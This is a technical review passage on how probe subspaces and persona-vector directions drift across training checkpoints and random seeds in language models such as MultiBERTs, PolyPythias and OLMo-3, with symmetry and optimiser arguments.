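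The uneven spacing of the checkpoints distorts this pattern. From step 100 to step 1,000 they are 100 steps apart, and from there to step 19,000 they are 1,000 steps apart. The official checkpoints, from Sellam and colleagues, are 20,000 steps apart at first and 100,000 later. The angles therefore become larger after step 1,000, just where the intervals become ten times longer. The scores also climbed steeply at that point, so learning did speed up, but the angles alone would not show it.

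The uneven spacing of the checkpoints also makes it harder to see how much the drift slowed down. A turn of 45 degrees took 1,000 steps early in training, while a turn of 5 to 20 degrees took 100,000 steps at the end. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, doesn't fully explain this pattern, because it rose roughly tenfold between steps 1,000 and 10,000 while the angle per interval stayed close to 45 degrees.

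Small turns can add up to a large one. Suppose for simplicity that the subspace is a single direction, and that it turns by an angle $\phi$ in each interval, each time towards a new, unrelated part of the space. After $k$ intervals, its cosine with the starting direction is $\cos^k\phi$. Turns of 45 degrees in each of the nine intervals between steps 1,000 and 10,000 would leave the direction 87 degrees from where it began, about as far from it as another seed's direction is. Over the 18 intervals from step 200,000 to the end, turns of 5 degrees would add up to 21 degrees, and turns of 20 degrees would add up to 71.

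These totals are only illustrative. Successive turns could partly cancel, or they could all go the same way and add up faster. Each measured angle also includes some estimation error, which doesn't accumulate because it is no larger for distant checkpoints than for neighbouring ones. Settling the question would require measuring the angle between distant checkpoints directly, which the study does not report. The models are public, and the early checkpoints are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but a direct comparison would have to stay within one set of runs.

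Part of the drift may also come from the layer weights. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the average depth at which the probes read increased. A probe that switches from a lower layer to a higher one can change direction even if neither layer has changed.

At least some of the late drift of 5 to 20 degrees is probably real, because codelengths kept falling long after some of the scores had levelled off. The part-of-speech probe, for example, had nearly reached its final score by step 10,000, but its codelength continued to shrink, so the models were still changing how they represented parts of speech. The drift is small enough that noise could still account for some of it, and with only one probe per task and model, there are no repeated fits to measure how much.

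### The difference between seeds

The angles between seeds were above 80 degrees for every task at every step. How much this shows depends on the number of classes, because more classes give larger subspaces, which overlap more by chance, and on how the researchers combined the angles. Their formula gives one angle per class, and they don't say how they reduced these to a single number.

The mean angle is the most likely choice. Müller-Eberstein's thesis applies the same measure to an earlier comparison of syntax across languages, and that comparison used the mean. The smallest angle can be ruled out for parts of speech, where it would be about 60 degrees even for unrelated subspaces. The result would be much weaker if it were based on the largest angle, because two 51-dimensional subspaces can share 50 dimensions and still have a largest angle of 90 degrees.

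For random subspaces at width 768, the mean angle would be:

| Task | Classes | Mean angle by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 2 | 88° |
| Sentiment | 2 | 88° |
| Question answering | 2 | 88° |
| Natural language inference | 3 | 87° |
| Topic | 20 | 82° |
| Syntactic dependencies | 36 | 79° |
| Named entities | 37 | 79° |
| Parts of speech | 51 | 77° |
| Semantic tags | 69 | 75° |

(The named-entity task has 18 types of entity. Each has one label for its first word and another for the words that follow, and a further label covers everything else.)

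For the four tasks with the most classes, a mean angle above 80 degrees is higher than chance, so there is no sign that the seeds share anything in raw coordinates. The prior may explain why the subspaces are further apart than random ones. If each probe uses only a few axes, two unrelated probes will share some axes completely and others not at all, which gives a few angles near 0 degrees and many near 90. The total overlap, measured by the squared cosines, is the same as for random subspaces, but the mean angle is higher. For semantic tags, this can raise the mean above 80 degrees.

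For the smallest tasks, a threshold of 80 degrees could miss a weak similarity. About 95% of random pairs of two-class probes would have a mean angle between 86 and 89 degrees, so a mean of 81 would be very unlikely by chance. But the overlap would still be slight, because the cosine of 81 degrees is 0.16. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues describe the subspaces as close to orthogonal, which is accurate with or without such a similarity.

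Before training, each seed's weights are drawn independently at random, so any similarity between seeds is due to chance. After two million steps on the same corpus with the same objective, the angles between seeds were still above 80 degrees, so training had evidently done little to align their raw coordinates.

Randomness in fitting the probes may have contributed to the gap. The researchers list the seeds for their experiments as 0 to 4, the same numbers as the models' seeds. If each probe used its model's number, the fitting seed varied between runs but not within them. Reusing the same labelled texts throughout biases the comparison in the same direction. Neither effect is likely to explain most of the gap. Li and Ni fitted no probes, yet they found almost no correlation between matching coordinates in image classifiers trained from different seeds.

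### Same initial weights, different data

EarlyBERTs provided a comparison that the researchers had not originally set out to make, between runs with the same initial weights but slightly different data. To check that the new runs were a fair substitute, they continued them to step 40,000 and compared them with the official models of the same seed. The subspaces were about 60 degrees apart. The study thus covers five kinds of pair:

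| Pair | Initial weights | Training data | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring checkpoints, steps 1,000 to 10,000 | same | same run | about 45° |
| Neighbouring checkpoints, end of training | same | same run | 5–20° |
| EarlyBERTs and MultiBERTs, same seed and step | same | similar corpus | about 60° |
| Two EarlyBERTs seeds, same step | different | same corpus, same order | over 80° |
| Two MultiBERTs seeds, same step | different | same corpus, different order | over 80° |

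Müller-Eberstein and colleagues were surprised that models with the same initial weights but different data were more alike than models with the same data but different initial weights. They concluded that initial conditions affect the representation more than minor differences in the data do.

In one respect, the evidence is stronger than they suggest. The new corpus contained 109 million sentence pairs, and a run uses 256 per step, so by step 20,000 it has used about 5.1 million, or 5% of the total. If the official runs independently shuffled a corpus of similar size, two models with the same seed had trained on almost entirely different text by then, even where the corpora overlapped. Yet their subspaces were much closer than chance would give. The two EarlyBERTs seeds had trained on the same text in the same order, so different initial weights were enough on their own to make their subspaces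 nearly orthogonal.

This comparison still doesn't cleanly separate the effects of data and initial weights, because the pairs start at different angles. Two models with the same initial weights are identical at step 0, so their angle starts at zero, and training on different data widened it to 60 degrees. Two models with different initial weights are about as far apart at step 0 as chance allows, and training on the same data did not bring them closer. The first result shows how quickly different data can push models apart and the second shows that shared data doesn't align them, so neither puts the two effects on a common scale.

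The two changes also differ in size. Redrawing every initial weight changes the starting point as much as possible, but replacing one collection of English encyclopaedia articles and books with another changes the data only slightly. Training on computer code instead might have produced an angle well above 60 degrees. The two sets of runs overlap only at steps 20,000 and 40,000, at most 2% of the way through training, so the models could have drifted further apart later.

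For the comparison in the last row, the study isolates the effect of initial weights only during the first 1% of training. After step 20,000 it relies entirely on the official models, which can't be used to separate the effect of initial weights from that of data order.

The 60-degree result gives some information about drift within a run. If each run had made nine turns of 45 degrees in unrelated directions between steps 1,000 and 10,000, two runs with the same initial weights should have ended up almost orthogonal. They did not, so either the turns added up to less than the calculation above suggests, or the two runs turned partly in the same directions despite seeing different text. In the second case, the initial weights would partly determine the path a concept direction follows during training, as well as its starting point.

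### What the seeds had in common

The five seeds were very similar by most other measures, including probe scores and the timing of their improvement. In every seed, scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and more slowly after that. Scores for parts of speech and topic reached 90% of their final values within the first 10,000 steps, while those for syntactic dependencies and coreference reached that level at around step 100,000. Sentiment and natural language inference scores improved again after step 100,000. Question answering scores stayed close to chance throughout, so the subspace for question answering may not represent the task at all.

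The average layer that each probe used also varied little between seeds. The researchers calculated it as the centre of gravity of the probe's layer weights, $\sum_i \alpha_i i$. By step 500,000, the syntactic tasks had settled in the middle layers, topic had moved lower, and sentiment and natural language inference had moved higher. An auditor who retrains a probe on a new seed could therefore expect to detect sentiment about as well and at about the same depth, but could not expect the old probe's direction to work on the new seed.

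Angles between tasks are easier to interpret than angles between seeds, because both probes belong to the same model and so use the same axes. The subspaces for parts of speech and syntactic dependencies overlapped strongly. Those for question answering and natural language inference also shared some dimensions, as did the sentiment subspace later in training. The overlaps were strongest between steps 10,000 and 100,000 and weakened towards the end of training. They could be the same in every seed even if the directions differ, but the published figures don't show how much they varied between seeds.

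Müller-Eberstein's 2024 thesis interprets the seed result more cautiously than the original paper. It treats angles between probes as consistent within a model but not across models, even models that differ only in their initial weights, because a probe depends on the exact values of the activations and therefore on where each model stores the information. On this interpretation, two seeds whose probes are more than 80 degrees apart may still represent sentiment in the same way on different axes, so the angle is not evidence that their representations differ in kind.

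The thesis also describes spectral probing, which doesn't depend on the axes. It treats the values of each activation dimension along a text as a signal, separates that signal into slow and fast waves, and learns which frequencies matter for a task. Topic, for instance, changes slowly over a passage, while parts of speech change from word to word. The resulting frequency profiles were stable across six languages, although this experiment did not compare seeds. Researchers can use the profiles to compare tasks between models, but the profiles don't provide a direction for steering a model.

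In 2023, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues studied one size of encoder and warned that larger models that predict the next token might behave differently. van der Wal and colleagues have since applied the same kind of probe to PolyPythias, which has more seeds and a single set of runs from the first training step to the last. Other later work, including *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tests whether the large angles between seeds remain after a rotation aligns the models' axes.

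## Why do two seeds not share coordinates?

A transformer can produce exactly the same outputs with its residual stream rotated, so the large angles between MultiBERTs seeds don't show that the seeds represent concepts differently. Each seed's axes depend on its random initial weights, and nothing in training aligns them with another seed's.

### Rotating a model without changing its output

Consider a model whose residual stream has only two dimensions. Its one layer has a single neuron, which takes the dot product of the stream with its reading weights, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds that multiple of its writing weights to the stream. The model's output is the dot product of the final vector with the output weights. The second model below is the first with every vector turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$:

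| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Token vector | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Reading weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Neuron's value | 2 | 2 |
| Writing weights | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Stream after the layer | (2, 3) | (−3, 2) |
| Output weights | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Output | 5 | 5 |

The outputs agree for every token because a dot product doesn't change when both vectors rotate together. If sentiment lies along (1, 0) in the original model, it lies along (0, 1) in the rotated one. The cosine between these directions is zero, even though the two models use sentiment in the same way.

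Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved the general case while developing a method for shrinking language models. Write the stream as a row vector $x$ and let $Q$ be any orthogonal matrix. Multiplying the embeddings and every writing matrix by $Q$ on the right turns $x$ into $xQ$. Multiplying every reading matrix, including the final output matrix, by $Q^\top$ on the left undoes the turn, since

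$$(xQ)(Q^\top W_{\text{in}}) = xW_{\text{in}}.$$

Each layer therefore receives the same numbers as before, so its non-linear steps give the same results. All layers must use the same $Q$ because the stream adds their outputs together. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) applied random rotations to a trained model of 200 million parameters. The rotations changed its loss far less than a new random seed did.

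Normalisation layers, which control the size of the activations, restrict which rotations work. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length, so it is compatible with any rotation. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the all-ones direction, (1, 1, ..., 1). Both kinds of layer usually also multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale, which ties them to the axes. Ashkboos and colleagues remove both restrictions by building the subtraction into the preceding writing matrices and the scales into the following reading matrices. This leaves a plain RMSNorm and does not change the model's output.

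This works if each layer normalises only its own copy of the stream, as in the Pythia models. *QuaRot* (2024) lists this arrangement among its assumptions. BERT instead normalises the stream itself after every addition, so the learned scales affect what the stream carries forward as well as what the next layer reads. Building the scales into the reading matrices therefore isn't enough, and an arbitrary rotation of a trained BERT would generally change its output. Relabelling the coordinates, such as swapping the 5th with the 90th throughout the model, still leaves the output unchanged, because it changes neither the average of the coordinates nor the length of the vector, and the learned scales can move with their coordinates.

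### The argument from relabelling

These symmetries show that two seeds could use different axes, but not that they do. That takes an argument about how training starts and proceeds. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves a version for simple feed-forward networks, and the same steps work for a transformer's residual stream:

1. The training software draws the initial weights independently, and the distributions are the same for every coordinate of the stream. Relabelling the coordinates of a new model therefore gives another starting point that was just as likely.
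2. Training preserves the relabelling. The relabelled model has the same outputs and the same loss, and its gradients are the original ones with the labels changed. The optimiser applies the same rule to every weight, so its updates are also the original ones with the labels changed. After any number of steps on the same data, the two models still differ only in their labels.
3. At any training step, then, a sentiment direction $v$ is exactly as likely as $Pv$, where $P$ is any matrix that reorders the coordinates. Across all possible seeds, every coordinate of $v$ must have the same average, so the average direction is a multiple of the all-ones direction.
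4. Two seeds are independent, so the expected dot product of their directions is the dot product of the averages. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ have length 1, and $m$ is the average cosine between the concept's direction and the all-ones direction, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(v_1, v_2)] = m^2.$$

The exception for the all-ones direction makes little difference. If $m$ is 0.1, the expected cosine between seeds is 0.01, and subtracting the average coordinate from each direction before comparing them removes it. In the Pythia models, which have separate input and output embeddings, reversing the sign of every coordinate at once is also a symmetry. This makes $v$ and $-v$ equally likely, so $m$ is zero.

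An average of zero could still hide large positive and negative cosines, but the same symmetry limits their spread. Take two directions of length 1 whose coordinates average zero, and relabel one of them at random. The expected square of their cosine is

$$\frac{1}{d} + \frac{1}{d(d-1)} = \frac{1}{d-1},$$

where the first term comes from the squares of the individual products and the second from the products of different pairs. This is almost exactly the $1/d$ that completely random directions would give. The calculation extends to subspaces, whose total overlap is also close to its chance level. Relabelling alone is thus enough to explain why the MultiBERTs seeds were more than 80 degrees apart.

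This argument holds for any number of training steps, so more training can't by itself make raw directions agree across independent initialisations, even if it makes the seeds' representations identical in every other respect. A test of whether late directions are more reproducible than early ones must therefore first remove the difference in axes. The argument also holds for any fixed sequence of training data, so giving two seeds the same text in the same order doesn't help either.

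In practice, step 2 holds only approximately, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of addition. A relabelled run would therefore gradually diverge from the original. The conclusion still holds as long as the rounding errors don't favour particular coordinates and the method for finding the direction treats all coordinates alike, as the difference of means and the usual penalised probes do.

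Two seeds are evidently not relabelled copies of each other, and the argument doesn't imply that they are. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, compared five fully trained MultiBERTs. For each of the ten pairs, they reordered one model's residual coordinates to match the other's, using correlations between activations on about 100,000 sentences. They then blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and recorded the loss barrier, which is the largest amount by which a blend's loss exceeded the average loss of the two originals.

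Matching the seeds' residual coordinates one to one by correlation raised the barrier to between 7.34 and 7.58, from 4.95 with the coordinates left in place. If the seeds had differed only in the order of these coordinates, the right reordering would have removed the barrier. By the symmetry argument, the original order is no better on average than a random one, so the matching also did worse than a random shuffle would have done. Reordering the neurons and attention heads inside the layers did lower the barrier, to 3.71, which suggests that the seeds have some components in common. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* also reports evidence against simple relabelling, in Pythia-70M. It fits a rotation between each pair of seeds, and the closest relabelling is only about 7% nearer to that rotation than leaving the coordinates alone. A random rotation would give the same figure.

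### Adam and privileged axes

With plain stochastic gradient descent, the argument could use every rotation, not only relabellings, because each update is proportional to the gradient, and the gradient rotates with the axes. According to *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023), if two transformers differ only by a rotation of the stream and train this way on the same data in the same order, their outputs agree at every step. If the initial weights also come from a Gaussian distribution that has the same shape along any set of axes, all rotations of a concept direction are equally likely. For fully connected networks, *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) lists these two conditions and a third, that any penalty on the weights must depend only on their overall length.

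MultiBERTs and PolyPythias both used versions of Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) traces Adam's dependence on the axes to this division. At the first step, the division leaves little more than the sign of each gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), Adam moves them along (1, 1), about eight degrees away from the gradient. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves the weights exactly along it. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that relabellings, with or without changes of sign, are the only orthogonal changes of axes under which Adam always makes the same updates, expressed in the new axes. The argument here therefore relies only on relabelling.

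Adam treats the stored axes differently from all other directions, so some of these axes can become special during training. Elhage and colleagues found that in a typical layer of their model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates were outliers, meaning they exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in the test text. They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. If no axis were special, the coordinates of an activation vector would follow a bell curve, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they measured the same activations along randomly rotated axes.

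Elhage and colleagues ruled out the obvious causes other than Adam in further experiments. When they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, the outliers remained and, if anything, became more extreme. To test whether the model depended on special axes, they trained it with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. It reached the same loss, and the stream's kurtosis stayed at about 3. This was also evidence against rounding as the cause, because a model that relied on special axes for numerical precision should have performed worse with the rotations. They suspected Adam but had not tested another optimiser.

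In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Caples and Neuhaus describe training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent. With Adam, the kurtosis ended more than 100 above the bell-curve value. With gradient descent, it stayed close to that value throughout training, although the model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) almost eliminates the outliers by having an Adam-like optimiser compute its running averages along rotated axes. *S2D* (2026), which reviews this work, concludes that the extreme values are mostly a by-product of optimisation and that models can do without them.

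Two seeds don't share coordinates, even if both have privileged axes, because every coordinate starts with the same chance of becoming an outlier. If each seed had 40 outliers out of 1,280 coordinates, they would share only about one. A concept direction that relies heavily on its seed's outliers will usually be slightly closer to perpendicular to another seed's direction than a random direction would be. In the rare case that the outliers coincide, the cosine between the two directions can be large.

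*BERT Busters* (2021) reports that each of six BERT-family models has a few outlier dimensions, which emerge early in training. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) notes that their positions are the same across a given model's layers. If these positions also stay the same across checkpoints, the outliers will make directions from one run look more stable, sometimes substantially. Suppose one outlier coordinate makes up 60% of a direction's squared length at two checkpoints, with the same sign in both. The cosine between the two directions would be about 0.6 even if the other coordinates had become unrelated. A shuffled-label baseline would reveal this inflation.

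### Runs that share initial weights

The argument fails at step 4 if two runs start from the same weights and differ only in the order of their data, because their directions are no longer independent. Relabelling the common starting point relabels both directions at once, and

$$(Pv_1)\cdot(Pv_2) = v_1 \cdot v_2,$$

so the cosine stays the same whatever the relabelling. Symmetry now gives no reason to expect a cosine near zero, and how far the two directions separate depends on the training itself. This fits the 60-degree angle between MultiBERTs and EarlyBERTs models of the same seed.

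Sharing only some weights can be enough to keep certain directions the same across seeds. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* tests this in a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. Five seeds had identical input and output weights, which stayed frozen while the four replications trained. A steering vector for nesting depth, which the shared output weights act on directly, worked almost equally well on the other seeds. At one of the strengths tested, its effect on them was 1.02 times as large as on its own seed. A vector that depended mainly on the layers in between did not transfer cleanly. In the same study, none of the three steering vectors tested on Pythia-70M transferred between seeds, which share no weights.

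### When two copies of a run separate

How far apart two related runs end up also depends on when they separate. In 2020, Frankle et al. and Fort et al. copied partly trained networks and continued training each copy with a different data order. Frankle et al. call two networks linearly mode connected if there is no loss barrier along the straight line between their final weights. Copies made very early ended up with a barrier between them, but copies made after the first few passes through the data did not.

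The barrier may reflect a difference in coordinates, because blending two networks' weights only works if their coordinates are compatible. For example, averaging a transformer's weights with those of a copy whose residual coordinates all have the opposite sign would cancel every weight that reads from or writes to the residual stream. A barrier can also arise because the networks compute different things.

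Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, separated the effect of timing from that of data order. They copied an image classifier partway through training, made one small change to the weights of one copy, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. The results depended strongly on when they made the change:

| Time of the change | Effect on the final networks |
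|---|---|
| At the start of training | Changing a single weight was enough to cause a barrier |
| 0.5% of the way through | The same changes caused much smaller barriers |
| After 50% | Only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, caused a barrier |

Earlier and larger changes also made the final activations less similar, as measured by a form of CKA. CKA ignores rotations, so the copies' representations must have differed somewhat beyond any rotation of their axes. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other didn't lower the barriers, so neuron order is unlikely to explain the divergence. Kwok and colleagues found that training was less sensitive with a longer warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises), larger batches and wider, shallower networks, and more sensitive with Adam. Even the most stable combination they tried left some barrier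 when the change came at the very start of training.

If language models behave like the image models, two PolyPythias runs with the same initial weights but different data orders separate before the first step, when separating has the largest effect. Two runs that separated halfway through training should end up much closer together. The image experiments can't show how many degrees closer, because they measured barriers and overall similarity instead of concept directions.

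For language models, Kwok and colleagues tested only fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). Starting from MultiBERTs checkpoints at steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000, they again found that changes early in fine-tuning caused larger barriers than later ones. But more pretraining did not always make the models more stable. On two of the five tasks, question answering and inference between sentences, the fully trained checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Fine-tuning checkpoints of OLMo, a larger decoder, on mathematics problems gave a similar result. The probes that Tsatsos moved from base models to their descendants remained usable after this kind of late separation, but these results give some reason to retest a probe after fine-tuning, however long the base model has trained.

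## How does drift within one run change as training proceeds?

Concept directions usually turn less from one checkpoint to the next as training proceeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found this pattern in PolyPythias, and a later study found it in a much larger model. The slowdown doesn't prove that the directions settle, because the learning rate usually falls over the same period and small turns can add up to a large one. In OLMo-3 7B, the earliest measurable directions were about 73 degrees from the final ones.

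### Neighbouring checkpoints in PolyPythias

van der Wal and colleagues used the same kind of probe as the MultiBERTs study, on seven of its nine tasks. They left out question answering and natural language inference. Within each run, they measured the subspace angle between the probe at one checkpoint and the probe at the next. The angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000, and then fell to around 20 degrees by the end of training.

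Most probe scores had levelled off by step 10,000, but the subspaces kept turning. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, some scores fell during the late period when the angles were small, so late turns could accompany a loss of information.

The pattern was similar at all five model sizes. The researchers listed the angles for every task and checkpoint at each size, then correlated the lists between sizes. The average correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.99 for probe scores. A high correlation means that the angles rise and fall together, but one model's angles could still be twice as large as another's.

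Angle sizes are also hard to compare between models, because subspaces have less room to differ in narrow models. The semantic tagging probe has 69 classes, and two 69-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space must share at least 10 dimensions. So in the 14M model, at least 10 of the 69 angles for this task are zero regardless of training.

The published curves are averages over seeds, with a shaded band for the standard deviation. Each angle compares two checkpoints of the same run, so a narrow band shows that runs drift at similar rates, but not that they drift towards the same place. If the sentiment direction turned by 20 degrees in every seed, the band would have no width, even if the seeds' directions were perpendicular to each other throughout. A narrow band is easy to misread as agreement between the seeds' directions, especially since the paper introduces these results by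 saying that token representations remain similar across seeds.

### Persona vectors in larger models

Angles between neighbouring checkpoints don't measure how far a direction ends up from where it started. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) also compared each checkpoint with the final one. They measured persona vectors, which are difference-of-means directions for character traits, in OLMo-3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints. The four traits were evil, sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous.

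At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the model a description of a character called Alex, who had either the trait or its opposite, and had the model continue sentences about him. A second language model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and showed the intended behaviour. They computed the persona vector from these, at layer 16 or 20.

The 17 checkpoints ranged from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens. At the earliest ones, the model couldn't write well enough to provide usable text, so the first vectors came from the checkpoint at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. Their cosine similarity with the final vectors was about 0.3, an angle of 73 degrees, and this similarity rose steadily as training continued. Neighbouring checkpoints had similar vectors throughout, with the largest changes early on.

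A cosine of 0.3 is still far above chance, since cosines between unrelated directions would have a standard deviation of 0.016 at this model's width of 4,096. Steering the finished model with the early vectors, by adding them to its activations, also made it express the trait more, even after instruction tuning. At five checkpoints, the researchers compared the checkpoint's own persona vector with a random vector and one computed from shuffled labels. The persona vector had three to ten times the effect, which suggests that this kind of effect is specific to the trait.

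An early vector can steer the finished model even if it isn't close to the final direction. If its cosine with the final direction is 0.3, then 30% of its length lies along that direction, so a large enough multiple will push the model as far that way as a smaller multiple of the final vector would. Vectors from later checkpoints generally had stronger effects on the finished model. The early vector evidently contains part of the final one, but most of it lies in other directions.

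Some of the 73 degrees may come from the text rather than the model's representation of the trait. Each checkpoint wrote its own examples, and their content changed during training, with sadism becoming more common in the evil continuations. Even within the same model, replacing the character descriptions with dialogues or stories produced evil vectors that were more than 60 degrees apart (cosines below 0.5). Running every checkpoint on one fixed set of texts would separate a change in the examples from a change in the representation.

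Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, and found less drift. They attribute this to the late start of its public checkpoints. The first is at 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of the way through training. The equivalent point in OLMo-3, about 85 billion tokens, comes after much of the early change, so the smaller drift is not evidence that Apertus has more stable directions. Early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still steered the instruction-tuned Apertus, but vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it.

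Drift can jump partway through training instead of shrinking smoothly. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied directions for six emotions in the model CrystalCoder, using checkpoints 15,000 steps apart. Each checkpoint was briefly fine-tuned on dialogues before it was measured. The cosine between directions from different checkpoints dropped suddenly near the point where adding the direction began to change the model's output. For anger, that point came about 68% of the way through training.

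The checkpoints were evenly spaced, so wider gaps between them can't explain the drop, but the method could have contributed. She and her colleagues took the direction along which the differences between paired examples varied most. If a concept's signal is weak, that direction may be mostly noise, as they say it was early in training. So the drop may mark the point where the method first detected the emotion, rather than an abrupt change in how the model represented it.

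Each of these larger models comes from a single training run, so the 73 degrees in OLMo-3 can't be compared with a between-seed distance.

### How small turns add up

The MultiBERTs example relied on the rule that $k$ independent turns of $\phi$ leave a cosine of $\cos^k\phi$ with the starting direction. To see why, let $v_k$ be the direction after $k$ intervals, with length 1. Then

$$v_{k+1} = \cos\phi\; v_k + \sin\phi\; n_k,$$

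where $n_k$ is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to $v_k$. If each $n_k$ is random and independent of the earlier ones, its dot product with the starting direction $v_0$ averages zero. Each interval therefore multiplies the expected cosine with the start by $\cos\phi$.

Ten turns of 20 degrees would leave a direction about 57.5 degrees from where it started, and thirty would leave it about 81 degrees away. These angles would vary little by chance in a wide model. At width 768, the angle after thirty turns would typically vary by about two degrees either way.

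The total would be different if the direction hovered around a fixed value, moving back as often as it moved away, or if it always turned the same way. All three patterns give the same angle between neighbours:

| Pattern of turns | 1 interval | 4 intervals | 10 intervals | 30 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering around a fixed direction | 20° | 20° | 20° | 20° |
| Independent turns | 20° | 39° | 57.5° | 81° |
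| Every turn the same way | 20° | 80° | past 90° | past 90° |

For PolyPythias, the total also depends on which checkpoints the researchers probed, which the paper doesn't specify. The release has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, but the paper's benchmark tests use only every tenth of these after step 3,000. Between steps 13,000 and 143,000, probing every checkpoint would give 130 intervals, and probing only the benchmark checkpoints would give 13. Independent turns of 20 degrees per interval would add up to almost exactly 90 degrees over 130 intervals and about 63 degrees over 13. The real angles were larger than 20 degrees for much of this period, so both totals would be too low if the turns were independent. If the subspaces were hovering around one orientation, both would be far too high.

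The start-to-end cosine similarity of 0.3 measured in OLMo-3 is compatible with independent turns. There were 14 intervals between the first usable checkpoint and the last, so if the turns were independent and equal, each would have a cosine of about 0.92 (the fourteenth root of 0.3), or a turn of 23 degrees. The intervals weren't equal, but the same test works by comparing 0.3 with the product of the 14 actual cosines between neighbouring checkpoints. A product well above 0.3 would mean that the turns tended to go the same way, and one well below it would mean that they partly cancelled.

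The steady rise in similarity to the final vector is weaker evidence of settling than it appears, because similarity would also rise if the direction kept turning at a constant rate. If a direction turned by 20 degrees in an unrelated way in each interval, its cosine with its final value would be 0.15 thirty intervals before the end, 0.54 ten intervals before, and 0.94 one interval before. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also plotted the vectors' paths on a two-dimensional map, where most traits moved along a coherent path to a stable endpoint. But a random walk in many dimensions can also look smooth on such a map, so the map doesn't establish whether the directions settled.

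In PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues compared answers instead of directions. They measured how well each checkpoint's answers to multiple-choice questions agreed with the same run's final answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement reached about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed there until step 10,000, and then rose until the end. The subspaces were turning fastest while agreement was flat. Agreement must reach 1 at the last checkpoint, whether or not the model has settled.

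Estimation noise makes these totals too high. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) gives an idea of how large this noise is for refusal directions in models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Directions recomputed from resampled prompts mostly had cosines above 0.9, but these fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in some layers of the post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, which is larger than the late drift in PolyPythias. Using the same texts at both checkpoints cancels some of this noise, but fitting the probes may add more.

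Suppose noise alone would put two estimates of an unchanged direction 15 degrees apart. A measured turn of 20 degrees would then reflect a true turn of only about 13. After thirty independent turns of that size, the measured angle from the start would be 65 degrees, rather than the 81 expected if each 20-degree turn were all real movement. Comparing late checkpoints 1, 4, 10 and 30 intervals apart would help separate continued movement from noise and from hovering around a fixed direction, because only continued movement makes the angle grow with the gap.

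### Even and logarithmic spacing

The choice of checkpoints can create or hide a slowdown in drift. Suppose a direction turns by 20 degrees, always the same way, each time the number of training steps doubles. With checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, the angle between consecutive checkpoints is always 20 degrees, so drift appears constant. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the angle is 20 degrees between steps 1,000 and 2,000, 2.8 degrees between steps 10,000 and 11,000, and 0.3 degrees between steps 100,000 and 101,000, so drift in the same run appears to nearly stop.

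The gaps between PolyPythias checkpoints double up to step 512, so part of the rise in the angles before step 1,000 probably comes from the longer gaps. After step 1,000, the checkpoints are evenly spaced. If the researchers probed all of them, or used a wider but constant gap, the late fall in the angles reflects a real decrease in movement per step.

The uneven spacing of OLMo-3's checkpoints strengthens the evidence that drift slowed. The gap between checkpoints grew from 8 billion tokens, just after the first vectors appeared, to 1.8 trillion between the checkpoints at 1.2 and 3.0 trillion. The vectors still changed less across the later gaps, so they must have drifted far less per token. But the last two gaps are only about 100 billion tokens each, so the close agreement between the final checkpoints is weaker evidence of convergence.

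### Smaller steps or convergence?

A falling learning rate could slow the drift without bringing the directions closer to a stable value. Adam scales its updates so that the learning rate largely determines how far the weights move. All else equal, halving the rate would roughly halve the angle a direction turns between two checkpoints, if that angle is small.

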